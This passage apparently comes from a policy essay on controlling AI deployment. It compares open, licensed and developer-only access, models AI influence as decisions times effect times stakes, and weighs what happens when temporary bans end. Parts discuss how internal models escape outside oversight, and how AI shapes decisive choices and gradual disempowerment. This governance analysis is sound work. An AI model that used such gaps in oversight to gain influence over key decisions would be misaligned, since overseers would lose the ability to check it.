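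Brinton's rule would make internal progress visible and give a developer a reason to make a model safe enough for release before relying on it. But it would also give the developer a stronger reason to release a dangerous model, because the developer couldn't otherwise use the model for research. The rule would need an exception for safety tests, and a regulator might struggle to tell those tests apart from ordinary research.

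The table compares open release, licensed access and use by a developer or state alone.

| | Open release | Licensed access | Developer or state alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Anyone with suitable hardware | Approved customers or tasks | One organisation or a few offices |
| Delegated authority | Whatever each user allows | What the licence and supplier allow | Potentially very high, for example in AI research or military command |
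| Who directs the systems | Up to millions of users | Customers, within the supplier's rules | A few executives, officials or officers |
| Who can detect misuse | Victims and police, often too late | The supplier and regulators, from records of use | Insiders, and any outside evaluators they admit |
| Main route to AI influence | Many ordinary decisions | Work and advice for approved customers | Building successors and advising on a few decisive choices |

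Misuse is probably hardest for outsiders to detect when only its developer has the system. Even with public models, only researchers with enough computing power can do the work needed to hold developers accountable, according to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026). With an internal model, they also need the developer's permission. METR had that permission at Anthropic but still couldn't publish most of its best evidence.

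But a developer and a government may check each other. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, in March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the dispute was still in court after the shutdown. Exclusive access is more dangerous if the company and the government work together or one controls the other.

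### Does less deployment mean less AI influence?

A rough measure of AI influence is

n × d × v

where n is the number of decisions AI takes part in, d is how much its dispositions change the chance of a particular outcome, and v is how much is at stake. If AI advises on 100 million ordinary decisions a year, changes 0.5% of them and the average stake is $100, its influence amounts to $50 million. If it also advises on ten decisions worth $1 billion each and changes the chance of one outcome by 5 percentage points, that adds $500 million.

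A law that removes 95% of the ordinary uses but none of the uses in the ten big decisions reduces the total from $550 million to $502.5 million, or by about 9%. If the leaders who keep their access then rely on AI more, so that it shifts those ten decisions by 6 points instead of 5, the total rises to $602.5 million, more than before the law. Money is a crude measure of what matters in a war or a constitutional crisis, but the same arithmetic would apply to lives.

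Less deployment reduces the influence that AI builds up over many ordinary decisions, such as through a shared bias in medical advice. It also slows gradual disempowerment, as long as institutions still need people. But it may hardly reduce AI's influence over a few decisive choices, such as how to train the next model or whether to use force. MacAskill and Davidson mention Mikhail Gorbachev, who repeatedly refused to use military force as the Soviet Union disintegrated, despite intense pressure from hardliners. If an AI had been his closest adviser, its character might have mattered a great deal even if nobody else in the country had used it.

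People also tend to take more care over decisions like Gorbachev's than over a loan application. A president can ask generals and diplomats for their views, which limits how much one AI adviser can influence the outcome. But a company with no serious rival faces little competitive pressure over its AI's character. MacAskill and Davidson think there might be only one leading company at the crucial time, and that a country far enough ahead could choose the character of its military AI quite freely.

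These exceptions depend on what the control doesn't cover. If it also limited developers' internal AI research and the use of AI in military command, it would reduce influence over decisive choices as well. But inspectors would then have to monitor work that companies and armies have strong reasons to keep secret.

### When control ends

Control over deployment may not last. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, cite legal scholars who consider regulation by the president less stable than laws passed by Congress. The US restrictions of 2026 ended too soon to show much about the effects of lifting a ban after AI has improved for years.

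Suppose a five-year ban on AI claims handling begins when AI costs $45 an hour and human work costs $50. If the cost of AI falls by 40% a year, it will be about $3.50 an hour when the ban ends. Without the ban, insurers would have started with a saving of $5 an hour and switched gradually as it grew. Instead, they can all start saving $46.50 an hour on the day the ban ends. Claims handlers at many companies could then lose their jobs at about the same time, which would make it harder for them to find new ones.

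Insurers would also be less prepared than if they had used weaker systems first. They would have less evidence of how often AI makes mistakes in real claims, and no staff used to supervising it. This inexperience might slow them down, or competition might push them to skip the checks. A ban on developing AI would leave a smaller backlog, because nobody would have built the better models yet. But if chips kept getting cheaper, developers might catch up quickly once the ban ended.

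When the ban ended, developers that had kept using AI internally could also release models with abilities that outsiders had never been able to study. If AI had doubled the pace of their research, five years of work would have produced what used to take ten. These developers would then have a large advantage over everyone else, including the regulators who had to decide whether the models were safe.

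A temporary ban can be worthwhile if people use the time to prepare. Researchers could find better ways to monitor AI, governments could settle who pays for its mistakes, and insurers could run small trials if the law allowed them. Workers could bargain for shares in AI companies or for legal rights that would outlast the ban. They would have to bargain before the ban ended, since a strike is a much weaker threat once employers can replace the strikers with AI.

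A government could also lift the control in stages, for example by letting AI read 10% of scans in the first year, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. Hospitals would discover problems while they still had enough radiologists to take over. However, the government would have to resist pressure from AI companies and hospitals to go faster.

A government might also lift only part of the control. Leicht observes that officials often partly reverse emergency restrictions on AI, but usually leave some in place. For example, Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July 2026, but Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved US organisations.
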